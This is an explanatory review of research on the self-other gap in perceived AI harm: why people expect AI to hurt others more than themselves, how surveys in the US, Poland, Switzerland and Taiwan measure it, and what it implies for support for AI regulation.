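# Seeing AI as a greater danger to others than to oneself, and what this does to support for regulation

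## The self-other gap and the two things it might do

The self-other gap is the difference between the harm a person expects for others and the harm they expect for themselves. Researchers have studied it since the early 1980s, at first for mass media and illness and in the past few years for artificial intelligence (AI). Many people expect AI to harm others more than themselves. Researchers disagree about what follows for AI regulation. Someone who feels safer than everyone else might want rules to protect the rest, or might see little need for rules.

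A school nurse answering a telephone poll about AI might expect it to put many people out of work and fake videos to fool many voters. She isn't worried about herself, because she doesn't expect schools to let a chatbot look after sick children, and she thinks she can spot a fake video.

Many Americans share at least the first half of her view. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 7 in 10 adults said that AI would cut jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March, found that 41% of employed respondents were somewhat or very worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI. The difference between these figures does not measure the gap, because the pollsters asked different questions, and a person can expect job losses without worrying about them.

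Suppose the pollster asks the nurse whether she would back a law restricting what AI companies may sell. He also asks whether she has taken any precautions herself, such as agreeing a password with her parents in case someone clones her voice and rings them for money. Research on mass media and research on health point to opposite answers to the question about the law.

### Davison's hypothesis

The media research starts with the American sociologist W. Phillips Davison and a story he heard a few years after the Second World War. Japanese forces had aimed leaflets at black American soldiers at Iwo Jima, with the message that Japan had no quarrel with them and that they should surrender or desert. Davison knew of no sign that the leaflets swayed a single soldier. Yet the unit's commanders withdrew it the next day, and a reshuffle of its officers followed. If the leaflets achieved anything,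 they did so through officers who were not the intended readers and who feared for the loyalty of other men. (The story is only suggestive, since commanders withdraw units for all sorts of reasons.)

Davison (1983), in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, drew a two-part hypothesis from cases like this. The perceptual part is that people exposed to a persuasive message generally think it has a greater effect on others than on themselves. The behavioural part is that this belief can lead to action, whatever the message's actual effect on its audience. Davison thought the pattern might explain censorship, since the censor never admits to being influenced and worries only about others with "impressionable minds". The effect is named after the grammatical third person because people expect the message to influence "them" rather than "me" or "you".

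Davison's evidence was thin. He ran four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each, on matters such as campaign advertising, and on average the participants thought others were more affected than themselves. He also used two national surveys from 1945, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Third Person Effect*. Nearly four in five Americans said that news of the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitude to Jews in the United States. In one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. Both answers can be true, because if one person in five changed their mind, then other people's attitudes did change. Davison also asked whether people overestimate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves, but a gap between the two ratings cannot show which is wrong, or whether either is.

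The perceptual half of the hypothesis has since held up better than the behavioural half. In *Another Point of View* (2023), a set of essays for the hypothesis's fortieth anniversary, the communication researcher Douglas McLeod ranks the perceptual half among the most robust findings in the field. Ben Lyons and Ye Sun, also in the collection, are much more sceptical of the behavioural half. They point out that across studies the gap correlates with behaviour at only about r = .11 to .15, which accounts for one or two per cent of the variation between people, and that nobody has shown the link to be causal. Another contributor, Zhongdang Pan, thinks researchers have had their priorities backwards, because Davison opened his article with scenes of people deciding what to do, while his followers have spent forty years mostly measuring perception and treating action as an afterthought.

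Writers often use one name for both halves. *Third-person perception* properly means the belief that a message or technology affects others more than oneself. *Third-person effect* means the claim that this belief changes what people do or support. The nurse clearly has the perception, but whether she shows the effect depends on what she says about the law and why.

### Weinstein's unrealistic optimism

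Three years before Davison's article, the psychologist Neil Weinstein published *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. Overall, they rated their own chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones.

In a follow-up, *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems*, Weinstein (1982) asked 100 Rutgers University students to rate their risk of 45 illnesses and causes of death against that of other students of their sex, from −3 (much below average) to +3 (much above). If nobody was biased, the ratings should average about zero, but for 34 of the 45 the average was significantly lower. The students felt safest from drug addiction (−2.13), fairly safe from lung cancer (−1.30) and much less so from heart attacks (−0.40). Ulcers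 were the only problem for which they rated their own risk significantly above average.

The error is in the group's answers taken together. Any one student who claims a below-average risk of lung cancer may be correct, as Weinstein stressed, and a non-smoker probably is, but they cannot all be below average. Even the group result needs some care. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note* (2011) objects that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern for purely statistical reasons. A more neutral term, *comparative optimism*, covers anyone who rates their own risk below that of others, whether or not they are mistaken. It suits the nurse, whose job may be safer than most.

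Comparative optimism is similar to third-person perception, but Weinstein's subject was the chance of misfortune, whereas Davison's was susceptibility to influence, or how far a message would change your own mind and other people's. Someone who denies being swayed by propaganda is making a claim about their own judgement, while someone who expects to avoid diabetes may only be thinking of their family history.

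AI involves both susceptibility and misfortune. The nurse is talking about susceptibility when she says that fake videos will fool others, but about misfortune when she says that others will lose their jobs, since a translator who loses work to a machine has not been gullible. Some harms combine the two, such as a voice-cloning scam, which works only if the criminal targets you and you believe the call.

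### Measuring the gap

Media researchers usually measure the gap by asking people to rate the *presumed effect on self* and the *presumed effect on others*, then subtracting the first rating from the second. Four imagined people, each rating the harm they expect from AI on a scale from 1 to 7, show why the subtraction can mislead. The last three columns give the support for regulation expected from each person under three rival accounts.

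| Respondent | Harm to self | Harm to others | Gap | If the gap drives support | If harm to others drives it | If both must be high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School nurse | 2 | 6 | 4 | Highest | High | Lower |
| Translator | 6 | 6 | 0 | Middling | High | Highest |
| Unworried plumber | 2 | 2 | 0 | Middling | Low | Lower |
| Illustrator who thinks only her own trade is in trouble | 6 | 2 | −4 | Lowest | Low | Lower |

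The first account is the third-person effect in its strict form: support rises with the presumed effect on others and falls with the presumed effect on self. The second takes its name from *The influence of presumed influence* (Gunther and Storey, 2003). In this model, people perceive some effect of a message on others and react to that perception, whether or not they compare others with themselves. Gunther and Storey tested the model on a maternal health campaign in Nepal, so it isn't limited to harmful messages or hostile reactions. Under the third account, the *second-person effect*, support is strongest among people who think that both they and others are affected. *Support for deepfake regulation* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025) compares these accounts using a Swiss survey about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI.

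The nurse has a larger gap than the plumber and supports regulation more. The gap could explain the difference in support, but the nurse also expects more harm to others than the plumber does, and that alone could explain it. The translator helps separate these explanations because she is as worried about others as the nurse is but has no gap. Many published studies blur the distinction, and it takes some statistics to tell the two apart.

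The illustrator has a *first-person perception*, meaning she thinks she is more affected than others. This is common for benefits but unusual for harms. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT in *I see a double-edged sword* and found that people tended to believe they would benefit more from it than others would.

*Sociotropic concern*, which is concern for how society as a whole will fare rather than for oneself, fits none of these ratings neatly. Political scientists used the term for voters who judge a government by the national economy rather than by their own pay. The nurse could feel it without thinking anyone else more gullible or more exposed than she is. Mass unemployment would shrink the tax revenue that pays for her school, and if fake videos swung an election, she would be governed by the winner like everyone else. In a survey, her concern may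 well look like a high presumed effect on others, although she is worried about a society she also lives in.

### Two opposed predictions

The first prediction, which media researchers call the "other-protection" hypothesis, is that people who think others are vulnerable will want rules to protect them. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* (2023) describes this as an altruistic motive to shield others from harm, which drives support for censoring undesirable content. On this view, the nurse backs the law because she expects fake videos to fool her neighbours, and her confidence about herself doesn't weaken that reason.

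The nurse's motive may be less kind. In his introduction to the essays in *Another Point of View*, Mike Schmierbach raises the possibility that people who think themselves better than average are also more willing to dictate what others may watch. Self-regard would then produce both the gap and the support for restrictions, and neither would cause the other. If a survey recorded only the two ratings and the nurse's view of the law, we could not tell self-regard from altruism.

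The second prediction is that people who feel safe will not bother with rules or precautions. Weinstein found some support for this in the 1982 study. Students also rated how much they worried about each health problem and how interested they were in doing more to reduce their risk. Worry and interest were strongly correlated (r = .78). Students worried less about the problems they were most optimistic about, and so were less interested in taking precautions against them. Once Weinstein took worry into account, optimism had no significant effect of its own, which suggests that feeling safe weakens the motive to act by reducing worry.

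This is difficult to apply to the nurse because Weinstein compared health problems rather than people. He showed that students were more eager to guard against the hazards they felt exposed to, which doesn't show that the more optimistic students were less careful. He also didn't ask about laws. Extending the argument to regulation takes the extra step of arguing that rules have drawbacks, such as more expensive or less useful AI tools, and that a person who expects no harm to herself gets little in return for accepting them.

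Some polling makes that step look reasonable but doesn't establish it. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, reports on a July survey of 1,000 registered voters for the advocacy group Third Way. She concludes that voters worry most about technology's immediate risks to themselves and their families, and that they want guardrails. If fear for oneself drives the demand for rules, people without that fear should demand less. But voters as a whole can hold both opinions without one causing the other, and Third Way campaigns on policy, so it has an interest in how the result is interpreted.

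The first prediction depends on the 6 the nurse gave for others, and the second on the 2 she gave for herself. Both effects could be real and cancel out, in which case a large gap would not predict support for regulation or opposition to it.

The two predictions also conflict only over support for the law. Only the second applies to *protective behaviour*, meaning the steps a person takes to lower their own risk, because a password agreed with her parents does nothing for strangers. So the nurse might, without contradiction, support a law for everyone else's sake and never set up the password. Supporting a law in a poll takes almost no effort, whereas setting up the password takes a slightly awkward phone call.

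### What counts as support for regulation

Both predictions mention "rules", but survey researchers have measured support for very different kinds of rules. These range from outright bans to milder measures such as labels and other transparency requirements, like those the European Union's AI Act imposes on systems that generate or manipulate images.

Researchers often combine several of these into one score. Vogler and colleagues averaged answers to four items: a general ban on deepfakes, a regulatory framework for prohibiting them, regulation by the state, and self-regulation by platforms. People who liked one tended to like the others, so the average is defensible. But it gives a middling score both to someone lukewarm about all four and to someone who wants platforms to police themselves so that the state stays out. Other questions are narrower than they look. The Annenberg Public Policy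 Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their own area. Blocking data centres is a way to restrict AI, but people may want to do it because of their electricity bills.

The most important distinction is between *restrictive action*, which limits content or technology by rule, and *corrective action*, which individuals take in response, such as checking or rebutting a claim. People can favour one and reject the other. In the ChatGPT survey, Chung and colleagues found that people who thought they could use the program much better than others were less supportive of government regulation and more supportive of literacy programmes, which teach people to use it better. The nurse might likewise want lessons for the neighbours who fall for fake videos, but oppose a ban that would also take away a tool she trusts herself to use.

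## How much more AI harm people expect for others than for themselves

The school nurse, who rated the harm from AI at 2 for herself and 6 for others, is an extreme case. When American adults answered similar questions on a seven-point scale, the average gap was about half a point.

The half-point difference comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run since 2021. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a supplement to it that 1,099 US adults completed between May and July 2023. Three later surveys also asked the same people about themselves and about others. Paweł Muniak analysed answers from 1,029 Polish adults, collected in September and October 2025, for Uniwersytet SWPS's *To nie mnie zastapi AI* (roughly, "It isn't me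 that AI will replace"). The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, polled over 1,500 American workers for *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults.

| Survey | About oneself | About others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, agreement from 1 to 7 | "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally": 4.39 | The same for "people in the USA": 4.94 | 0.55 |
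| Bullock and colleagues, agreement from 1 to 7 | As above: 4.39 | The same for "future generations of people": 5.07 | 0.68 |
| Uniwersytet SWPS, probability from 0 to 100 | AI will negatively affect the working or private life of you or those closest to you | The same for the average citizen of your country | 2.44 |
| Economic Innovation Group, share choosing each answer | AI is a threat that "could harm" the respondent's own career prospects or satisfaction at work: 24% | AI threatens to "significantly reduce the availability or quality of jobs": 42% | 18 points |
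| Gottfried and colleagues, share choosing each answer | AI's impact on them personally over the next 20 years will be negative: 31% | AI's impact on society over the next 20 years will be negative: 40% | 9 points |

Every row shows more expected harm for others, but the gaps are hard to compare because their units differ. Researchers commonly put such gaps on the same scale by dividing them by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. The standard deviations for the AIMS statements run from 1.75 to 1.93. Dividing each gap by the average standard deviation of the two statements being compared gives about 0.3 for people in the USA and 0.4 for future generations. By the usual rule of thumb in psychology, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Vogler and colleagues found a larger gap for deepfakes in their Swiss survey.

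An average gap of this size could mean that most people have a small gap, or that a few people like the nurse have a big one. The percentages who agreed with each statement help a little in deciding between these. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports them for the main AIMS survey of 2023, which had a separate sample of 1,169 adults. Among those with an opinion, 58.7% agreed that AI may be harmful to them personally, 70.4% that it may be harmful to people in the USA, and 74.7% that it may be harmful to future generations.

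An American who thinks AI may harm her should also think it may harm people in the USA, since she is one of them. If everyone answered consistently in this way, only about 12% saw a danger to Americans but none to themselves, and about five in six of those who saw a danger to Americans also saw one to themselves. So the nurse is in a minority. The typical person who sees a greater danger to others is also worried about themselves, but a bit less.

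Interviews give a similar impression. For *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, researchers interviewed 45 people in Mexico, the United States and the United Kingdom in 2024, all of whom followed the news closely online. They admitted that AI-generated misinformation could fool them, but thought other people were more vulnerable. On the nurse's scale, that sounds more like a 5 for themselves and a 6 for others than a 2 and a 6. But interviews can't provide precise ratings, and 45 people who follow the news closely don't represent the populations of three countries.

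### Who the "others" are

Part of the AIMS gap follows from the wording. The statement that AI "may be harmful to people in the USA" is true if AI may harm some of over 300 million people, while the statement about "me personally" is true only if it may harm the respondent. Even a respondent who thought she was exactly as exposed as everyone else would have good reason to agree more strongly with the first statement. The same applies to asking about "society", as Pew did.

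The comparison with future generations has a different problem. Respondents don't belong to that group, so there is no overlap, but future generations will live with AI for much longer and with much more powerful versions of it. The extra 0.13 points that people added for them may reflect the longer time in which things could go wrong, and have little to do with how people compare themselves with others.

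The Polish survey avoids both difficulties, at least in its questions about others. Respondents estimated, from 0 (completely impossible) to 100 (quite certain), how likely AI was to negatively affect the life of the average person in their city, their country and the world "in the coming months or years". They also estimated this for themselves and those closest to them. This comparison is much fairer because it sets the respondent's own circle against a typical individual over the same period.

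With the fairer comparison, the gap almost disappears. Respondents rated the risk to the average person in their city 1.20 points above their own, the risk to the average Pole 2.44 points above, and the risk to the average person in the world 3.72 points above. All three differences are statistically significant but tiny on a 100-point scale. The Polish gap for fellow citizens is about 2.4% of the scale, while the AIMS gap for people in the USA is about 9% of its scale. Polish women gave ratings 4.87 points higher than Polish men, a larger difference than any of the three gaps between respondents' ratings for themselves and for others.

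Muniak's study at Uniwersytet SWPS also reports standardised gaps of 0.23 for the average citizen and 0.35 for the average person in the world. These are similar to the AIMS gaps but probably not comparable with them. They imply a standard deviation of only about 10.6 points, and people's ratings on a 0–100 scale usually vary far more. Muniak's statistical model adjusts for some people rating everyone high and others rating everyone low, and he seems to have divided the gaps by only the variation left after that adjustment, which makes them look bigger.

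However, the Polish question about oneself also covered "those closest to you", with family and friends given as examples. This may well have narrowed the gap, though nobody can say by how much. A retired bus driver may expect no harm from AI for himself, but have a daughter who translates contracts for a living. Counting her should raise his rating, because harm to any one of several people is more likely than harm to one particular person.

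Muniak reads the results as unrealistic optimism, the bias that Weinstein studied, and stresses how general it is. The size of the gap did not differ significantly with sex, age, education or employment. Pensioners, students and people in work all rated the risk as slightly greater for others than for themselves. This is good evidence that the tendency is widespread, though weak, but it does not show whether the respondents were mistaken about their own risk.

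### Losing work

The gap looks much bigger for jobs. In the Economic Innovation Group's poll, 42% of workers saw AI as a threat to jobs in general, and 24% saw it as a threat to their own career. Most of the difference is in the middle answer, with 38% expecting AI to make little or no difference to their own career and 24% saying the same about jobs in general. The shares who saw AI as an opportunity were closer, at 31% for their own career and 28% for jobs in general. So workers who see AI as a greater threat to other people's jobs than to their own mostly seem to expect that it will have little effect on them, rather than that they will benefit from it.

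The question about a person's own career also set a much lower bar. AI counted as a threat to a career if it "could harm" the person's opportunities or job satisfaction, but it counted as a threat to jobs only if it "significantly" reduced their availability or quality. With the same bar for both, the gap would probably have been wider than 18 points. However, the question about jobs has the same defect as the one about people in the USA, because AI can threaten jobs in general without threatening most careers.

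Researchers have started to look for this gap within single occupations. *Other People's Problems*, a conference abstract, describes surveys of music industry practitioners and undergraduates. The musicians' survey asks about AI displacing them and others in creative work, and the students' survey asks about AI eroding their own academic skills and those of their peers. The researchers expected both groups to see themselves as safer, a pattern they propose calling "comparative AI optimism". They had not finished collecting data when they wrote the abstract, and report only that early results support their hypothesis. If the pattern holds up, it will be harder to attribute to differences between jobs than the gap in national polls, because respondents are comparing themselves with people who do similar work.

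Pollsters disagree about whether people who use AI see the threat differently. In the Economic Innovation Group's poll, workers who didn't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to see a threat to jobs, but only 18 points more likely to see one to their own career. The gap between seeing a threat to jobs and seeing one to their own career was therefore about 13 points wider among non-users. The think tank suggests that using AI acts as a kind of exposure therapy, because users discover what it can't do.

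The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) casts doubt on this. It adds a second round of polling, from June and July 2026, to the spring survey. In the summer round, 58% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for employment over the next ten years, as did 59% of light users and 57% of heavy users. Only 29% of heavy users expected AI's impact on the United States as a whole to be negative, against 54% of non-users, so people who use AI more do have a better opinion of it, but not of its effect on jobs. The Economic Innovation Group polled only workers and Annenberg polled all adults, which may account for some of the disagreement but is unlikely to account for 31 points.

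### Harm and "impact"

Pew's questions are the best recent source on how Americans compare their own prospects with society's, because the wording is the same for both. But Pew asks whether AI's "impact" will be positive or negative, rather than asking about harm. An accountant who expects AI to take half her clients but also to find a treatment for her mother's dementia could reasonably answer that its impact on her will be positive, even though she expects it to hurt her badly.

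In Pew Research Center's full breakdown, 31% of people expected AI to have a negative impact on themselves, and another 27% expected an equally positive and negative one. For society, the figures were 40% and 31%. People who say "equally" presumably expect some harm. Including them, 58% expected at least some harm to themselves and 71% expected at least some harm to society, which widens the gap from 9 points to 13.

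Some of what looks like personal confidence may just be people declining to guess about their own lives, since 19% weren't sure how AI would affect them personally, compared with 13% who weren't sure about society. Leaving out everyone who was unsure, 38% expected a negative impact on themselves and 46% a negative impact on society, so the gap shrinks slightly, to 8 points. Because no single version of the gap is the correct one, a reasonable summary of the Pew data is that it is around ten points, and quoting it to the nearest point is too precise.

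### Whether the gap has narrowed

AI use has grown quickly since the AIMS supplement. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of US adults now use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier and more than twice the share in 2023. People who once thought of AI as something that affects factory workers may now see it doing parts of their own job, so one might expect the gap between the harm they expect for others and for themselves to shrink.

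There is no good evidence that the gap between the harm people expect AI to do to others and to themselves has changed over time. The gap was 12 points in the 2023 AIMS figures and 9 points in Pew's 2026 figures, but AIMS asked about possible harm and Pew asked about overall impact, so the different wording could account for the whole drop. Detecting a change would require asking the same pair of questions in different years.

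*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a survey of a new nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. It combined harm to oneself, to Americans and to future generations into one index of perceived threat, which averaged 4.72. The same average calculated from the 2023 AIMS supplement is 4.80. Overall worry about AI therefore hardly changed, but people could have become more afraid for themselves and less afraid for others, or the reverse, without changing the average.

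Annenberg's second round doesn't settle it either. The share expecting a negative impact on the United States fell from 42% in the spring to 39% in the summer, a change within the margin of error. The pollsters asked in the spring how worried people were about losing their own job or hours, but didn't repeat that question in the summer. Four months is also a short time to look for a change of this kind.

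Another approach is to compare people who use AI a lot with people who don't, and guess that the second group will come to resemble the first. The Economic Innovation Group's poll supports this guess, since its users had a narrower gap. But age points the other way. Young Americans use chatbots far more than old ones do, and about three-quarters of those aged 65 and over never use them. Yet in Pew Research Center's figures the gap is widest among the young:

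| Age | Negative for them personally | Negative for society | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 37% | 48% | 11 points |
| 30–49 | 30% | 39% | 9 points |
| 50–64 | 28% | 38% | 10 points |
| 65 and over | 28% | 35% | 7 points |

The differences between age groups are small and could be partly noise. They are still surprising, because the question covered the next 20 years, and an 80-year-old has an excellent reason to think that AI in 2046 will be somebody else's problem. (Some of them may have said they weren't sure, as 29% of the oldest group did when asked about themselves.)

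The Annenberg Public Policy Center's data on jobs show a similar gap. Among adults under 30, 69% expected AI to be bad for employment, the highest share of any age group, but only about a third of those in work were worried about losing their own job or hours. Among people aged 30 to 49, 57% expected AI to be bad for employment, and almost half of those in work were worried about their own job or hours. The two questions come from different survey rounds and aren't a matched pair, but every age group answered both, so the much sharper contrast among the youngest is still meaningful. Frequent use of AI hasn't led young Americans to see their own prospects and everyone else's as the same.

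### Benefits, and who uses AI

People mostly don't expect others to get more of AI's benefits, which they would if they simply thought AI would affect others more. Pew Research Center found that 23% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on them personally, but only 16% expected a positive impact on society. This fits the first-person perception that Chung and colleagues found for ChatGPT. People who expected a negative impact on society outnumbered those who expected a positive one by 24 points, but the margin was only 8 points when they were asked about the impact on themselves.

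Social robots, which are designed to interact with people, are an exception, because participants rated them as better for others than for themselves. Liu and Hancock (2024), in *Social robots are good for me, but better for other people*, asked 816 Americans whether social robots were good, beneficial, useful and helpful. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.01 for themselves and 3.56 for others. The standardised difference was 0.69, and 0.62 when the researchers repeated the study, which is around twice the size of the AIMS gap for harm.

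Their earlier interviews suggest why. Older people said they didn't want a robot but thought one would be great for children who needed help with homework. An eleven-year-old girl, who didn't want one either, thought robots would be "more helpful for older people". They all saw robots as help for people who needed it, and didn't see themselves as needing it. Chatbots carry less of the stigma of needing help, and many people asked about them have already used one to write an email.

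Liu and Hancock also mention a 2022 national survey in which Americans rated AI as more beneficial to most Americans than to themselves, the opposite of what Pew found in 2026. The wording could again be responsible, since rating benefits is different from judging whether the overall impact is positive. People may also have changed their minds once they had chatbots of their own, as ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. How participants are recruited matters as well. Liu and Hancock used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Pauketat and colleagues found that participants from Prolific, a similar website, saw less risk from AI than a nationally representative sample did (4.47 against 4.72 on the threat index), and that differences in age, income or politics did not account for this.

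The largest gap is in how likely people think they and others are to use AI tools. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, describes two studies by Zoe Purcell and colleagues on tools that rewrite a person's messages, improve their voice or alter their face on video. Participants rated how likely they and other people were to use such tools. In the first study, 477 British adults gave average ratings of 2.80 for themselves and 3.73 for others on a five-point scale. In the second, 765 Americans used a scale from 0 to 100, and put their own likelihood at 40 and other people's at 71. That 31-point gap is more than ten times the gap Poles reported for harm to the average citizen on a scale of the same length.

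In the second study, the ratings for use were no different when the user openly disclosed the AI, so embarrassment about secretly using AI to write messages probably doesn't explain the gap. Participants also found it slightly more acceptable for others to use the tools than to do so themselves, so they were not simply accusing everyone else of cheating. Purcell and colleagues never specified who the "others" were, which may matter because someone who pictures a teenager always on their phone will give a higher rating than someone who pictures their sister.

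These answers date from 2021 and 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot, and they concern expected use of AI, which is different from expected harm. A cashier who never uses a chatbot can still lose her job to a machine. For some harms, though, the two are plausibly linked. A person who believes that others rely on AI far more than she does may also expect it to weaken their skills more than hers. But she could easily be wrong about how her use compares with theirs. If the participants were typical of the people they had in mind, the average rating for themselves should have matched the average rating for others, so they either underestimated how much they would use these tools or overestimated how much others would.

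## Why people expect others to be hit harder, and when they are right

Researchers have offered several explanations for why people expect AI to harm others more than themselves. People may be flattering themselves, or they may think they have the skill or control to avoid the harm. They may have a crude idea of how other people think, or be comparing themselves with strangers they know little about. Or they may have learned about AI mainly from news about whole industries and countries, which doesn't help much in predicting what will happen to one person. All of these could apply to one person at once, and only some of them would make that person wrong to expect less harm than others.

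Much of the evidence comes from research on mass media. Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), in *Understanding the third-person perception*, combined 372 measurements of the self-other gap from 106 studies. The gap appeared whatever procedures the researchers had used, so quirks of survey design probably don't produce it. But its size depended on whether it would be desirable for the message to influence people, and on whether the "others" were vulnerable, similar to the respondent, and likely to see the message.

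### Flattering oneself

Psychologists call the wish to think well of oneself *self-enhancement*. Falling for propaganda is embarrassing, so people may be quicker to expect it of others than of themselves. If this explains the gap, people should expect to be influenced more than others when being influenced is admirable, such as when an advertisement persuades a father to spend more time with his children.

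*The first-person effect* (Moser, Paul and colleagues, 2024) reports averages from the 2008 meta-analysis for the gap between the effect people expect messages to have on others and on themselves. The gap was 0.86 standard deviations for undesirable messages and 0.65 for ambiguous ones. For desirable messages it was −0.17, which was not significantly different from zero, so there was no clear gap in either direction.

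Moser and colleagues suspected that some of the "desirable" messages had distorted the result. Someone who can't stand rap may say that a rap song against violence had no effect on him, even though he agrees with every word. They reanalysed only the studies of advertising, where the message is plainly meant to persuade. The gap was 0.83 for undesirable advertisements and −0.47 for desirable ones, but the second figure comes from only seven measurements. Across a larger set of 33 measurements, all from public service announcements, the gap was −0.16. The reversal is probably real but small, and it depends partly on which studies the researchers left out.

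Self-enhancement can explain why Americans expected to benefit more than others from ChatGPT but less than others from social robots. Getting a lot out of a chatbot suggests that you are clever, while needing a robot suggests that you are frail or lonely. It's less obvious why self-enhancement would make people think their jobs are safer than other people's, since losing work to a machine doesn't suggest that you are gullible. The nurse might still take some pride in work that no machine can do.

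### Skill and control

People may also expect to avoid a harm because they think they know how. This would make the gap widest for harms that a careful or competent person can escape, which fits Weinstein's finding that students felt much safer from drug addiction than from heart attacks. With AI, the gap should be wider for fake videos than for a recession caused by automation, and widest among people who think they are good at spotting fakes.

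*Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect* (Chen and Chiu, 2026) tested the last of these predictions on 497 adults in Taiwan. Each participant read a false health message laid out like a post on LINE, the country's main messaging app. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages, and the researchers adapted the others from real rumours. A typical message claimed that drinking lemon water prevents 90% of cancers. Participants then rated how much the message would influence them and how much it would influence the general public.

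The gap was wider among people who rated their own AI literacy highly (β = .22, or about a fifth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of self-rated literacy, other things being equal) and among those confident in their ability to check information (β = .24). Their confidence had little to do with how easy the task was, since participants asked whether a person or an AI had written a message were right 53.2% of the time, barely better than chance.

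In an experiment by Chen and Chiu, short lessons narrowed the gap between the danger people thought AI posed to others and the danger they thought it posed to themselves. The experiment randomly assigned 378 people to a lesson on how AI works, fact-checking or emotional manipulation, or to read about travel. Compared with the travel reading, all three lessons narrowed the gap, by between 0.38 and 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. Chen and Chiu also write that AI literacy "amplified" the gap, but the random assignment makes the experiment much better evidence about the effect of teaching than the correlation with self-rated literacy. That correlation may only show that people who think highly of themselves do so on every question.

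The lessons may have worked by showing people how hard the task is. In the first part of the study, participants who found judging the message mentally demanding had a narrower gap (β = −.30). However, those who said the message confused them had a slightly wider gap, which this account does not easily explain. Chen and Chiu recruited participants through university courses, social media advertisements and community groups, so the figures may not hold for Taiwan as a whole.

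### Whom people have in mind

The nurse remembers noticing the odd hands in a suspicious video and looking the story up. She has never watched her neighbours do this, so she may picture them believing the video without checking. Chen and Chiu describe a version of this idea, in which people assume that they weigh the evidence themselves while everyone else relies on surface cues such as professional-sounding language.

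People with this crude picture of others assume that anyone who sees a message will fall for it, so the gap should depend on how likely the others are to see it. Another explanation, *social distance*, is that people expect more harm to others who are less like them or live further away. The nurse's father is close to her but spends all day on Facebook, while a fisherman in Finland is a stranger who never sees American political videos. She should worry more about her father if the crude picture explains the gap, and more about the fisherman if social distance does. Sun and colleagues found that both similarity and likely exposure made a difference, so neither explanation is enough by itself.

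The gap people see between themselves and others grows fairly consistently with distance. *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements* reviews earlier studies in which the gap grew as researchers described the others in more socially distant terms, and as the comparison moved from the respondent's home town to the whole nation. In the Polish survey of AI harm, the gap was smallest for people in one's own city and largest for the average person in the world. But distant people may also differ in ways that affect how much AI harms them. A Pole who thinks that AI will do more damage in countries without unemployment benefits could well be right, and isn't showing a bias about strangers.

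### News about everyone

News about AI and work is mostly about totals, such as the number of jobs at risk in a country, so readers learn that the workforce may change a lot but not whether their own jobs will be affected. Communication research's *impersonal impact hypothesis* holds that media reports change people's view of how serious a problem is for society, but mostly don't change their view of their own risk. If this explains why people see AI as a greater danger to others than to themselves, the difference should be smaller among those who have seen for themselves what AI can do.

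Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, tested this with a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults from December 2022. Rainie, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, had already reported from the same survey that 62% of adults expected AI in the workplace to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Ford excluded people without jobs and those who weren't sure, which raised the figures to 71% and 40% but left the gap about as wide.

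He then compared heavy users, who said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, with everyone else to test three possibilities. If experience makes the threat vivid, heavy users who expect a major impact on workers should be more likely to expect one on themselves. If people use their experience to reassure themselves that AI can't do their job, heavy users should be less likely to expect this. If people have a fixed habit of thinking themselves safer, heavy use should make no difference.

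The table gives the share of each group that expected a major impact on themselves, after Ford adjusted for industry, age, income, education and so on.

| | Expect no major impact on workers | Expect a major impact on workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 8.6% | 48.7% | 40 points |
| Heavy users | 8.8% | 59.1% | 50 points |

Ford calls the last column, written as a proportion, the translation rate. Expecting a major impact on workers raises the chance of expecting one on oneself by 0.40 among light users and 0.50 among heavy users. (At one point the paper's text gives the rates as 0.49 and 0.59, but those are the shares in the middle column.) The difference between the two rates is statistically significant and hardly changes without the adjustments. Ford concludes that familiarity with AI makes people more likely to see the threat as personal, and suggests that the gap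 between what they expect for others and for themselves will close as more of them use it.

A higher translation rate does not guarantee a smaller gap, though. Suppose that 70% of both light and heavy users expect a major impact on workers. Then about 37% of light users and 44% of heavy users would expect one on themselves, leaving gaps of 33 and 26 points. Most of the gap would therefore remain among heavy users. If heavy users were also more likely than light users to expect a major impact on workers, their gap could be just as wide. Ford writes that the two groups do not differ in their view of the impact on workers, but his tables don't include the comparison.

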